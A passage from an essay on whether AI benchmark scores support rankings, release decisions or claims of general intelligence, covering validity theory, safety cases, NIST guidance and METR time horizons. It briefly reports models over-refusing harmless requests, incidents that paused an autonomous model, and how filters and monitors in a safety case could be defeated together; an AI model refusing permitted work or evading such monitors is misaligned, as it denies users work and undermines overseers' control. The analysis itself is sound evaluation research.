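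This makes the index a useful research measure, but it has two problems as a claim about intelligence. The formula depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every *C* and every *D* would leave all the predictions unchanged. The number 167 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other numbers on the scale, and no point on the scale marks human-level intelligence.

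The formula also assumes a single ability instead of discovering one. It would give one number even to a model that was excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else. If many models were like that, the formula's predictions would fit badly, and researchers could tell that one number wasn't enough. But a good fit doesn't establish that models have a general ability, because other causes can make scores rise and fall together.

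### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark can stand for a general ability, because benchmarks are "inherently specific, finite and contextual". It compares AI researchers' mistake to that of a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book, which claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The monster Grover finds rooms for particular kinds of things, such as a Carrot Room, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

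They discuss claims to general ability in vision and language, and explicitly set AGI aside. But anyone who accepts their argument about vision should also accept it about intelligence as a whole, because intelligence covers far more than vision.

Much of their case concerns how researchers choose tasks. The creators of GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues. They discarded many for practical reasons, such as licences and awkward formats, and kept about nine tasks, all in English. ImageNet's creators took their categories from an existing database of English words. One study found that 45% of the photographs came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of weddings, and even of spices.

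Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks would not make a benchmark a complete test of general intelligence. They want benchmarks to test specific tasks in a stated setting, as the speech recognition tests of the 1980s did. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" is right about the benchmarks it examines, but its least convincing complaint is that benchmarks are finite. A pollster can learn about a country of 60 million people from a thousand interviews because she can draw names at random from a list of residents. There is no comparable list of all possible tasks. Two honest test makers could choose quite different tasks and both call their tests general, and nobody could show that either had sampled incorrectly.

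Raji and colleagues complain that test makers don't choose tasks systematically or with reference to a theory of the abilities they want to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this complaint with a human test battery that meets both requirements. The battery covers the abilities of a well-educated adult and leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a high score supports a claim about that range of abilities. Epoch's index is more open to this complaint because it depends on whichever benchmarks researchers have decided to build.

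Chollet, who designed an intelligence test, agrees with much of the opposing case. He calls pursuing AGI in an absolute sense "conceptually unsound" because people are specialists. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three and cannot do it in four. Chollet concludes that any claim that a system is intelligent must specify the range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we currently know how to test.

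Johnson (2026) rejects static tests altogether. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson argues that benchmarks help to create what they appear to measure, because a model's behaviour arises from its interactions with people and institutions. On that view, no fixed score is a property of the model alone. The argument is strongest for the values that models express, which are Johnson's main concern, and weaker for mathematics problems, because their answers do not depend on who asks.

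### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

If models have separate abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) by running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities, which the team sorted into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 tested aspects of safety, such as bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests.

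They first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best model barely beat the median model. On the other four, the scores seemed to depend on whether a model gave its answer in the expected form. One of these had instructions to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required two, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the capability a benchmark was labelled as testing had surprisingly little bearing on which others it agreed with, except for summarisation. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other.

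Averages can hide detail, so the team also examined answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks where this was possible. For each pair of benchmarks, they tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first by assigning the model a single ability level for both benchmarks and then a separate level for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

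| Benchmarks in the pair | Average gain in AUC from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both test knowledge | 0.002 |
| One tests reasoning, the other knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both test reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both test the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One tests refusal, the other over-refusal | 0.062 |

If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities in these models, assuming separate abilities should help most when one benchmark in a pair tests reasoning and the other tests knowledge. It helped slightly more when both tested reasoning. The last row of the table shows that the method can detect a difference when there is one. Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, and models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

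Scores on safety benchmarks correlated much less with each other, even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing, perhaps because a word like "bias" covers several different problems. Some safety benchmarks also seem to measure ability. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a model.

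The scoring method also strongly influenced how closely benchmarks agreed. The team compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using one statistical model to estimate how much a shared subject and a shared format each contributed to agreement. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. When the team classified format only by whether a benchmark used another AI model as the judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer predicted closer agreement.

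The pattern was the same for models released before and after October 2024. But the collection doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and every task was a single question and answer. Long tasks that require a model to plan and recover from mistakes might separate abilities that short questions don't. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't account for a dominant general ability that might raise scores on every benchmark.

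### Scale, shared training or one trait

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that people who argue about AGI have largely ignored this literature, since it contains a worked-out definition of general intelligence. If AI models also had a general factor, a model's score on tested tasks would be evidence of how well it would do on untested ones.

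There is decent evidence that models' scores on different benchmarks reflect something in common. Desai and colleagues could hardly separate reasoning from knowledge in models' scores. Zhang and colleagues found that model rankings on different benchmarks agreed much better once every model had been given the same practice. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many capabilities were highly correlated with the amount of computing used in training. In the title of one of these studies, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac ask whether the pattern indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement".

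The correlation with computing suggests another explanation. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Models differ enormously in scale, from less than a billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and larger models usually do better at most things. Suppose that the correlation between scale and scores is *a* on one benchmark and *b* on another, and that nothing else connects the two. The correlation between the benchmarks is then:

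r = a × b

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the benchmarks will correlate at 0.81, even though they have no ability in common. To look for a further connection, a researcher can estimate the correlation that would remain among models of equal scale:

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With *r* at 0.81, the result is zero. If *r* were 0.90, the result would be about 0.47, which would mean that something besides scale contributes to the correlation.

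Shared training could still explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, and many add similar exercises. A model that has had extra practice at multiple-choice questions will do better on multiple-choice tests in every subject. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so 53 models provide less evidence than 53 unrelated ones would. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their margins of error.

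A defender of the general factor can reply that scale and general ability are compatible explanations, because more computing may produce a general ability that raises all the scores. Correlations alone can't refute this, but they would look much the same if more computing simply gave a model more separate skills. A general ability should help with tasks unlike anything in training, whereas a stock of separate skills should not, so tests like ARC-AGI are worth having even though they don't stay useful for long. The first results on ARC-AGI-3 favoured the separate-skills account. The later ones are compatible with either account, since nobody outside the companies knows how they prepared their models.

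A general factor also cannot reveal that every model lacks an ability, because statisticians extract it from differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study did the same, researchers could find an almost perfect general factor even though none of the models could learn anything permanently.

Even a real general factor would have limits. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People's scores on tests of running, swimming and throwing would correlate, so it would be reasonable to talk about general fitness, but even the fittest person would not survive on the surface of Venus.

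The evidence suggests that a model that beats another on several capability benchmarks will probably beat it on the next one, provided the next one is of a familiar kind. Using benchmarks as research measures requires little more than that. The evidence does not support the claim that a high enough score shows general intelligence, because benchmark scores would correlate in the same way whether models had one general ability or many skills that improve together.

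### AGI in a contract

Money has also depended on the definition of AGI. According to a 2024 TechCrunch report cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. That definition did not involve benchmarks. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Later amendments may have replaced those terms too, so it is unclear from these accounts whether a declaration would have any legal effect today.

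One advantage of a profit threshold over a test is that accountants can check it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit is the wrong measure, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

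## The case for giving each use its own argument

A profit figure can be accurate to the dollar and still be poor evidence that a company's software is generally intelligent. Many specialists in educational and psychological testing likewise think a test score can be accurate while a conclusion drawn from it is mistaken.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of testing, held that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score and not to the test itself. For example, scores on a school arithmetic test may be good evidence of which pupils need extra lessons, weaker evidence of who would make a good accountant, and very weak evidence of who is the most intelligent. On this view, whether the test is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it, so each conclusion needs its own validity argument.

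In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued instead that a test is valid if the trait it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. By that standard, a thermometer is valid because heat makes the liquid inside it expand, and it stays valid even if a doctor draws a foolish conclusion from the reading.

Borsboom's and Kane's views lead to different conclusions about the invented test of 500 software flaws. The model solved 240 of the 250 tasks that came from published reports. If it did so by remembering the answers, then on Borsboom's view those tasks don't measure skill at finding flaws. Kane could agree that the results are poor evidence of that skill but still accept them as evidence that the model could help someone attack a machine without the latest updates.

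Borsboom's view makes it harder to defend a bad test with a clever argument. If general intelligence doesn't exist in machines, no argument can make a benchmark measure it. But researchers don't yet know whether one general ability or many separate skills produce high scores in language models, and evaluators can't wait until they do. A safety team may not need to know. If models that score above 85% regularly turn out to help attackers, the score is a useful warning whatever causes it, at least until a new kind of model doesn't fit the pattern.

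Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two views as complementary and adopt Kane's for benchmarks. Borsboom's view explains what it means for a test to measure something, and Kane's explains how people can justify the conclusions they draw from the test.

### Five steps from a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of a validity argument like this:

M(F) ∧ A → I

To defend a conclusion, I, drawn from the scores of a set of models, M(F), someone first states the conclusion exactly and lists the additional assumptions, A, under which it would follow from the scores. They then collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion until the evidence supports it. This often takes several rounds.

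Arguments about different benchmarks share many of the same steps, and the scheme picks out five.

| Inference | What it lets someone conclude | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do about as well on new tasks from the same source | The tasks are independent of the model, come from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up on related tasks and data, and tell us something about results under other scoring rules |
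| Conceptualization | It would do about as well on the broader task that the benchmarks stand for | The benchmarks capture the essentials of that task, cover the relevant cases, and reward good performance |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are diverse, the dataset is large, and it includes the relevant information |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a stated way | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

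The first three can be about a model's rank instead of its score, and a claim about rank is often easier to defend, as the ImageNet studies found.

Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others are sound, so people should spend most of their effort on the weakest. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) uses a similar idea to illustrate how several modest weaknesses can combine into a serious one. If a test of software agents loses 30% of its "valid signal" when someone generates the tasks, 20% when a program simulates the users and 25% when a judge scores the results, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this as a rough model, and he could not measure the judging stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, so the 42% is only an illustration.

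The predictability inference is the least familiar of the five. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate it with the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams tried to predict how American 15-year-olds were doing at school and at home. The teams had data from interviews with more than 4,200 families over 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether someone had been laid off.

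Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions of how people's lives will turn out will probably be poor when they rely on the data usually available, especially for young people from marginalised groups. They don't conclude that such predictions are impossible, for three reasons. First, the survey recorded 12,942 facts about each family, far more than the number of families, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. Second, later interviews with 40 of the families found things the survey had missed. One child, for example, did better at school than the models predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't asked about. Third, another study, of people in their 40s, reached 0.53 for hourly wages.

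The decision inference is a separate step because a correct reading of a score doesn't establish what anyone should do about it. An energy company might accept that one weather model has the best average accuracy but choose another that rarely fails to predict windless days, because those are the days it needs its backup power stations.

Fairness can also affect the decision. Caban describes a study of customer service agents in which speakers of African American Vernacular English had consistently lower success rates than speakers of Standard American English. A company that looked only at the average success rate could approve an agent that fails some groups of customers more often than others.

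### One score, three arguments

The researcher, the safety team and the person judging intelligence start from the same 80% score, but each needs different evidence to support their conclusion.

The researcher has the least to prove, because she claims only that her new method, at 80%, is better than the old one, at 74%. Suppose she runs both models on another 500 flaws, in a programming language that the first test left out, and they score 55% and 46%. Both scores have fallen by at least 25 points, but the new method is still ahead by nearly three standard errors, so her claim still holds.

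She does need evidence that the comparison was fair, which the other two don't. If the new model had been trained on ten thousand similar flaws and the old one on none, that training might explain the whole lead. She can check by training both models on the same set of similar flaws. That would not help the safety team, which has to judge the new model with the training it already has.

A drop of 25 points matters a great deal to the safety team because its policy depends on the score itself. The team also needs to know how the successes are spread across the tasks. Suppose two models both average 80%. The first always solves the same 400 tasks and never solves the other 100, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every task. With five attempts per task, the first model still scores 80%. The second fails all five attempts on only about one task in 3,000 (0.2⁵), so it will probably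 solve all 500. Both models fall below a threshold of 85% with one attempt per task, but an attacker who keeps retrying would get much more out of the second.

Then the team has to connect the test to real attacks. An intruder must choose a target, get past its defences and avoid notice, and the invented test covers none of this. OpenAI similarly says that evaluations of models that work on their own for long periods are most useful when they match the mix and length of tasks in real use. After incidents led it to pause internal use of one such model, the company built new tests from the failures it had seen. Public benchmarks barely cover some dangers. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

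Unlike the other two readers, the safety team also needs an estimate of harm. Suppose it asks 80 volunteers to carry out a simulated attack. Of the 40 who have the model's help, 12 succeed, compared with 5 of the 40 who don't. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17.5 points, so the model's true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 35 points. Even after this direct and expensive study, the team would have to decide under uncertainty, weighing a missed danger against needless restrictions and considering how much its safeguards would help.

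The person who wants to know how intelligent the model is has the most to prove, because they have to generalize from one kind of programming task to tasks that nobody has listed. Freiesleben and Zezulka, again following Kane, say that conclusions about a hidden ability also need a plausible theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and a test whose items represent the behaviour that the theory links to the ability.

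A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, and the 500 flaws leave out nearly everything people mean by intelligence. Scores can also rise or fall because of something irrelevant, such as how well the model copes with the answer format. Psychologists check for such problems by seeing whether scores correlate with scores on related tests and not with scores on unrelated ones. But they need a theory to decide which tests should be related. The researcher and the safety team don't need a theory of intelligence, and Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that anyone has an adequate one for language models.

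Sceptics face a burden of proof too. The model never solved 40 of the 500 tasks, and a sceptic might conclude that language models cannot do such work. This is a predictability inference, like the claim that nobody can predict how teenagers' lives will turn out. To support it, the sceptic would have to show that other models, better harnesses and more attempts also fail, and that the 40 tasks are solvable. When OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 could not reliably solve, it found serious faults in most of them.

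### What 445 benchmarks leave out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often people who build benchmarks supply at least part of these arguments. The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of those. The reviewers then answered a standard set of questions about what each benchmark's makers claimed to measure, how they chose and scored the tasks, and what they concluded.

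The papers had gaps at every stage of the argument. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most didn't fully establish even the first step, generalization. About 35% compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar, which would help with extrapolation.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as the definition of "harmlessness" is. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

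At least 27% of the benchmarks also relied partly on convenience samples, which are data chosen because they were easy to get. Such samples can subtly affect scores. For example, the writers of a mathematics exam that bans calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model that does well on those questions may still struggle with the same problems when the numbers are larger.

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid test of that subject, although contamination has probably inflated scores over time. They are less satisfied with the results as evidence of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest measuring each demand separately, and letting a model answer with a formula that the scoring program evaluates, so that arithmetic slips don't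 count as failures of reasoning.

The percentages are less exact than they look. One reviewer assessed most of the papers. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and these may be better or worse. But disagreement over what counts as a contested definition would hardly explain why five papers in six included no statistical comparison.

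### Saying what a test is for

Evaluators can keep the uses apart by stating, before testing begins, what the result is for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes this the first step in its guide. An evaluator might want to compare several models or assess whether one could assist cyberattacks, and this choice affects everything from which tasks to use to how to report the results. The guide gives the example of a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. If the company is worried about missing good candidates, it should score the system by how many of them the system finds. If it is worried about wasting time on bad ones, it should score how many of the system's picks deserve an interview.

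AI developers already publish statements of intended use for models, often in "model cards", short documents that describe a model's behaviour, purpose and limits. A benchmark could come with a similar statement, for example that its scores support rankings but not claims about safety. Critics could quote the statement, but it wouldn't bind anyone. SWE-bench's creators built it for research, and within a year OpenAI had adapted it for risk assessment. That proved useful, so a strict ban on unintended uses would have done harm. Somebody still has to judge whether there is enough evidence for a new use, and the International Network's guide explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results.

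In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The guidance sets out voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective and recommends that evaluators qualify their claims. It also notes that assessments of serious risks may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average.

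In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University praised the draft but called for much more attention to reliability. They had put 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability barely improved. They recommend that evaluators state whether a person will check the system's work, since 90% accuracy may be fine for an assistant but inadequate for a system that acts alone. For example, an agent that handles 1,000 refunds and gets 90% right makes 100 mistakes. If a clerk reviews every refund and catches 95 of the mistakes, five customers receive the wrong amount instead of 100.

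In August 2026, NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), each organisation using the framework starts from its own objectives instead of a one-size-fits-all test. This is close to what Kane recommended. But two companies with different custom tests can't compare their results, so a researcher who wants to rank models would still need a shared benchmark.

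Evaluators can also keep different questions apart when they report results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting a model's capability, how robust its behaviour is and how much its developer discloses as three separate kinds of evidence. A single safety score would let openness about testing make up for weak safeguards. Separate figures avoid this, but readers must then decide how much weight to give each one.

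### Private tasks and public results

Evaluators can also keep the tasks they score separate from the tasks developers practise on. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme, tests models on "blind" data that is not meant for training (Defense One, 2026). It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* contrasts the programme with public benchmarks, whose questions models may have seen in advance.

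Hiding tasks mainly supports the generalization step, because it makes it more likely that the model was developed independently of the test. It doesn't show that the tasks resemble real work, and it makes faults harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI and others could discover the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified because anyone could read the tasks. If the tests had been secret, outsiders would have seen only that progress had slowed at around 80%.

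Publishing the results for each task helps with that problem. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators release every question with the exact input the model received, its settings, its response and its score. With these records from repeated runs, a safety team could tell the model that always fails the same 100 tasks from the one that fails a different 100 each time. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to release transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. In transcripts from a customer service benchmark, they found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the accuracy scores did not reveal.

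The two measures conflict, because publishing a question and its answer makes it easier for developers to train on them. The item-level proposal acknowledges this risk and suggests keeping records of how people have used each item and whether it has leaked. An evaluator could also keep a set of tasks secret while it is in use, then publish the whole set when it is retired. Researchers would then get their data late, and the public would have to trust the evaluator in the meantime. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a release gate, because an attacker could also learn from published answers. The delay is more harmful to a researcher trying to understand why one method beats another.

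### Safety cases

A safety case applies the idea of a validity argument to a whole decision. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and think they could be useful for company policies and government regulation. A safety case always concerns a stated setting, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call a "given context" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. So a case for letting 50 security experts use a model would not justify releasing it to everyone.

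For the invented model, the main claim might be that releasing it with filters and monitoring will not meaningfully help people break into well-defended systems. The developer could support this by arguing that the model usually fails against such systems, that the filters block most dangerous requests and that the monitors catch people who keep trying. The score of 80% is relevant only to the first argument, and is mild evidence against it. The other two need separate tests.

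How the claims fit together greatly affects the chance that the model is safe. Suppose each of the three claims has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. If the model is safe only when all three are true, the chance that it is safe is 0.9³, or 73%. If any one would be enough, the chance is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. But the second figure depends heavily on independence. A single trick that defeated both the filters and the monitors would remove much of the protection at once. A good safety case includes a description of how its parts depend on each other, so that reviewers can look for such tricks.

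Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, wants a clear safety argument that others can check, ideally one that sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible. A checkable argument separates what a model can do from whether a particular release is safe, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Two people could accept every step, agree that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, and still disagree about whether to release the model.

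In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training as well as release. A safety case for training is harder to make, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. A developer could test earlier models and partly trained versions, but it would then have to extrapolate from one model to another as well as from one task to another. The argument would probably have to rely more on containment. OpenAI had already moved in that direction in August, when it extended the security requirements for Astra to all its other cyber-related work. Good containment can protect people even if the developer has misjudged what the model can do, but a model that is good at breaking into systems is also harder to contain.

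### The burden on a fast-moving field

Critics can reasonably say that this approach takes too much work. Anthropic estimates that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for less than five months before withdrawing the recommendation, so a validity argument that took six months to write would have been finished too late.

But most uses don't need anything like a full safety case. The researcher can defend her ranking with a fair comparison, a margin of error and a second set of tasks. Caban similarly recommends requiring more consistent scoring when more depends on the result. On a measure where 1 means the judges agree perfectly, he would accept 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.70 for scores of safety or bias, but require 0.80 when a score decides whether a product can be released. The last two figures are his own proposals, and another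 expert might choose different ones. Bean and colleagues also don't expect every benchmark to meet all their recommendations, but they ask its makers to explain any they skip.

Some of the work is also reusable. An argument that a set of tasks represents real attacks still holds when a new model appears, although someone must check again for contamination and saturation. Every run already produces results for individual tasks, even if evaluators usually throw them away.

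The objection is strongest for releases, where the argument is long and delay is expensive. But a developer doesn't need to finish a safety case before it takes precautions. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra after a few days of testing because it couldn't rule out a danger. A developer needs the full argument only to relax the precautions or release the model without them. That puts most of the burden on the developer, which benefits from the release and knows the most about the model. Validity arguments still can't prevent a competitor from gaining time by skipping the work.

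### Persuasive arguments for bad decisions

More troubling, a developer could decide first and write the argument afterwards. It has the data, chooses the experts and usually knows which answer it wants. A capable team could probably produce a respectable case for releasing almost any model. The procedure can also become routine. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that once a framework is established, its questions tend to become checkboxes, and completing the process can matter almost as much as understanding its purpose.

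A written argument is still easier to attack than a bare decision. Suppose the developer argues that its model is safe because it scores 80%, below the threshold of 85%. A critic can point out that the model reaches 91% with five attempts. The developer must then defend the assumption of a single attempt or give up the conclusion. Kane's method also calls for evidence for and against each condition, so readers can see that a case listing only favourable evidence is incomplete.

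Giving each use its own argument also lets outsiders check whether a company is consistent. A developer may present an 80% score as proof that its model can secure real software in the launch announcement, then say in the safety case that finding the flaws in a test is weak evidence that the model could carry out real attacks. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so anyone who reads both documents can ask the company why the test predicts success at securing software but not at attacking it.

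None of this helps much if outsiders can't see the argument or the evidence, or if nobody outside the company can reject the argument. Buhl and colleagues accept that more must be done before safety cases can substantially inform decisions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the people who recommend, make and oversee the decision all belong to the company or its board.

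## Whether one set of test conditions can serve every use

A developer can run a test once and use the result in separate arguments for ranking its model, releasing it and calling it intelligent. All three arguments then depend on the same harness, budget and scoring rule, although each use needs different ones.

A researcher comparing models wants to test them all under identical conditions, so that any difference in scores comes from the models. A safety team wants to measure the best performance a skilled user could get from a model, even if that requires a harness built only for that model. Someone judging a model's intelligence wants to exclude help that does the model's reasoning for it, because the score would then partly reflect the work of whoever built the harness.

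Suppose a model solves 60% of the 500 invented tasks in a plain harness and 85% in a harness that an engineer spent two weeks adapting to the model. The researcher should use the 60%, unless the rival models also got two weeks of an engineer's time. The safety team should use the 85%, because an attacker could hire an engineer too. The person judging intelligence has to find out what the engineer added. A checklist of common flaws would supply the engineer's knowledge, but a bigger memory might only let the model use knowledge it already had.

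The three uses don't always conflict. If a model fails with every kind of help, or succeeds without any, the result can serve all three. But several of the most discussed results of 2026 fell between these extremes.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. People use it to track progress, judge risk and forecast when much more capable AI will arrive. It doesn't measure how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

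METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the version that METR used for most of 2026. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The suite has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. A program can score every answer.

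METR adapts its test conditions to each model. It first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes failures that have little to do with the model's ability. It then runs the main test, with several attempts per task. This is a compromise between researchers, who want the same conditions for every model, and safety teams, who want to see the most each model can do.

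METR then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives exactly 50% when *t* equals *h*. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. METR picks the *h* and β that best fit the model's results, and can then calculate the horizon at any success rate *p*:

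horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 2/3 has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. At a success rate p of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and raising 1/4 to the power 1.5 gives 1/8 of the four hours. On the same curve, the horizon is 32 hours at 20% and about 15 seconds at 99%.

Another model might have a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. This model ranks below the first at 50% but above it at 80%, so even a researcher who only wants a ranking has to choose a success rate.

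A safety team might care most about the 20% figure, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt at a 32-hour task had an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time. In practice, retrying helps less, because repeated attempts at a task often have the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

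A company that wants to hand over work without checking it would prefer the 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. According to a METR post by one of the method's main authors, measuring it would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

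### Good for trends, rough for single models

The horizon works best for tracking progress over several years. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were only six hours, the doubling time would be 5.4 months, so even an error that large in one model's horizon would barely change the trend.

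The uncertainty matters more to anyone who has to make a decision about Opus 4.6 alone. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the upper limit of its ability was hard to estimate.

The choice of statistical model also affects the measured horizon. METR analysed this in March 2026, after correcting a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter. In one experiment, the analyst changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. In the original data, the model's failures on a few very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the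 50% horizon and lowered the 80% one. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. METR thinks those scores were legitimate. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower the horizon by 25% to 40%. All these figures lie within the original interval, and METR's analyst thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does.

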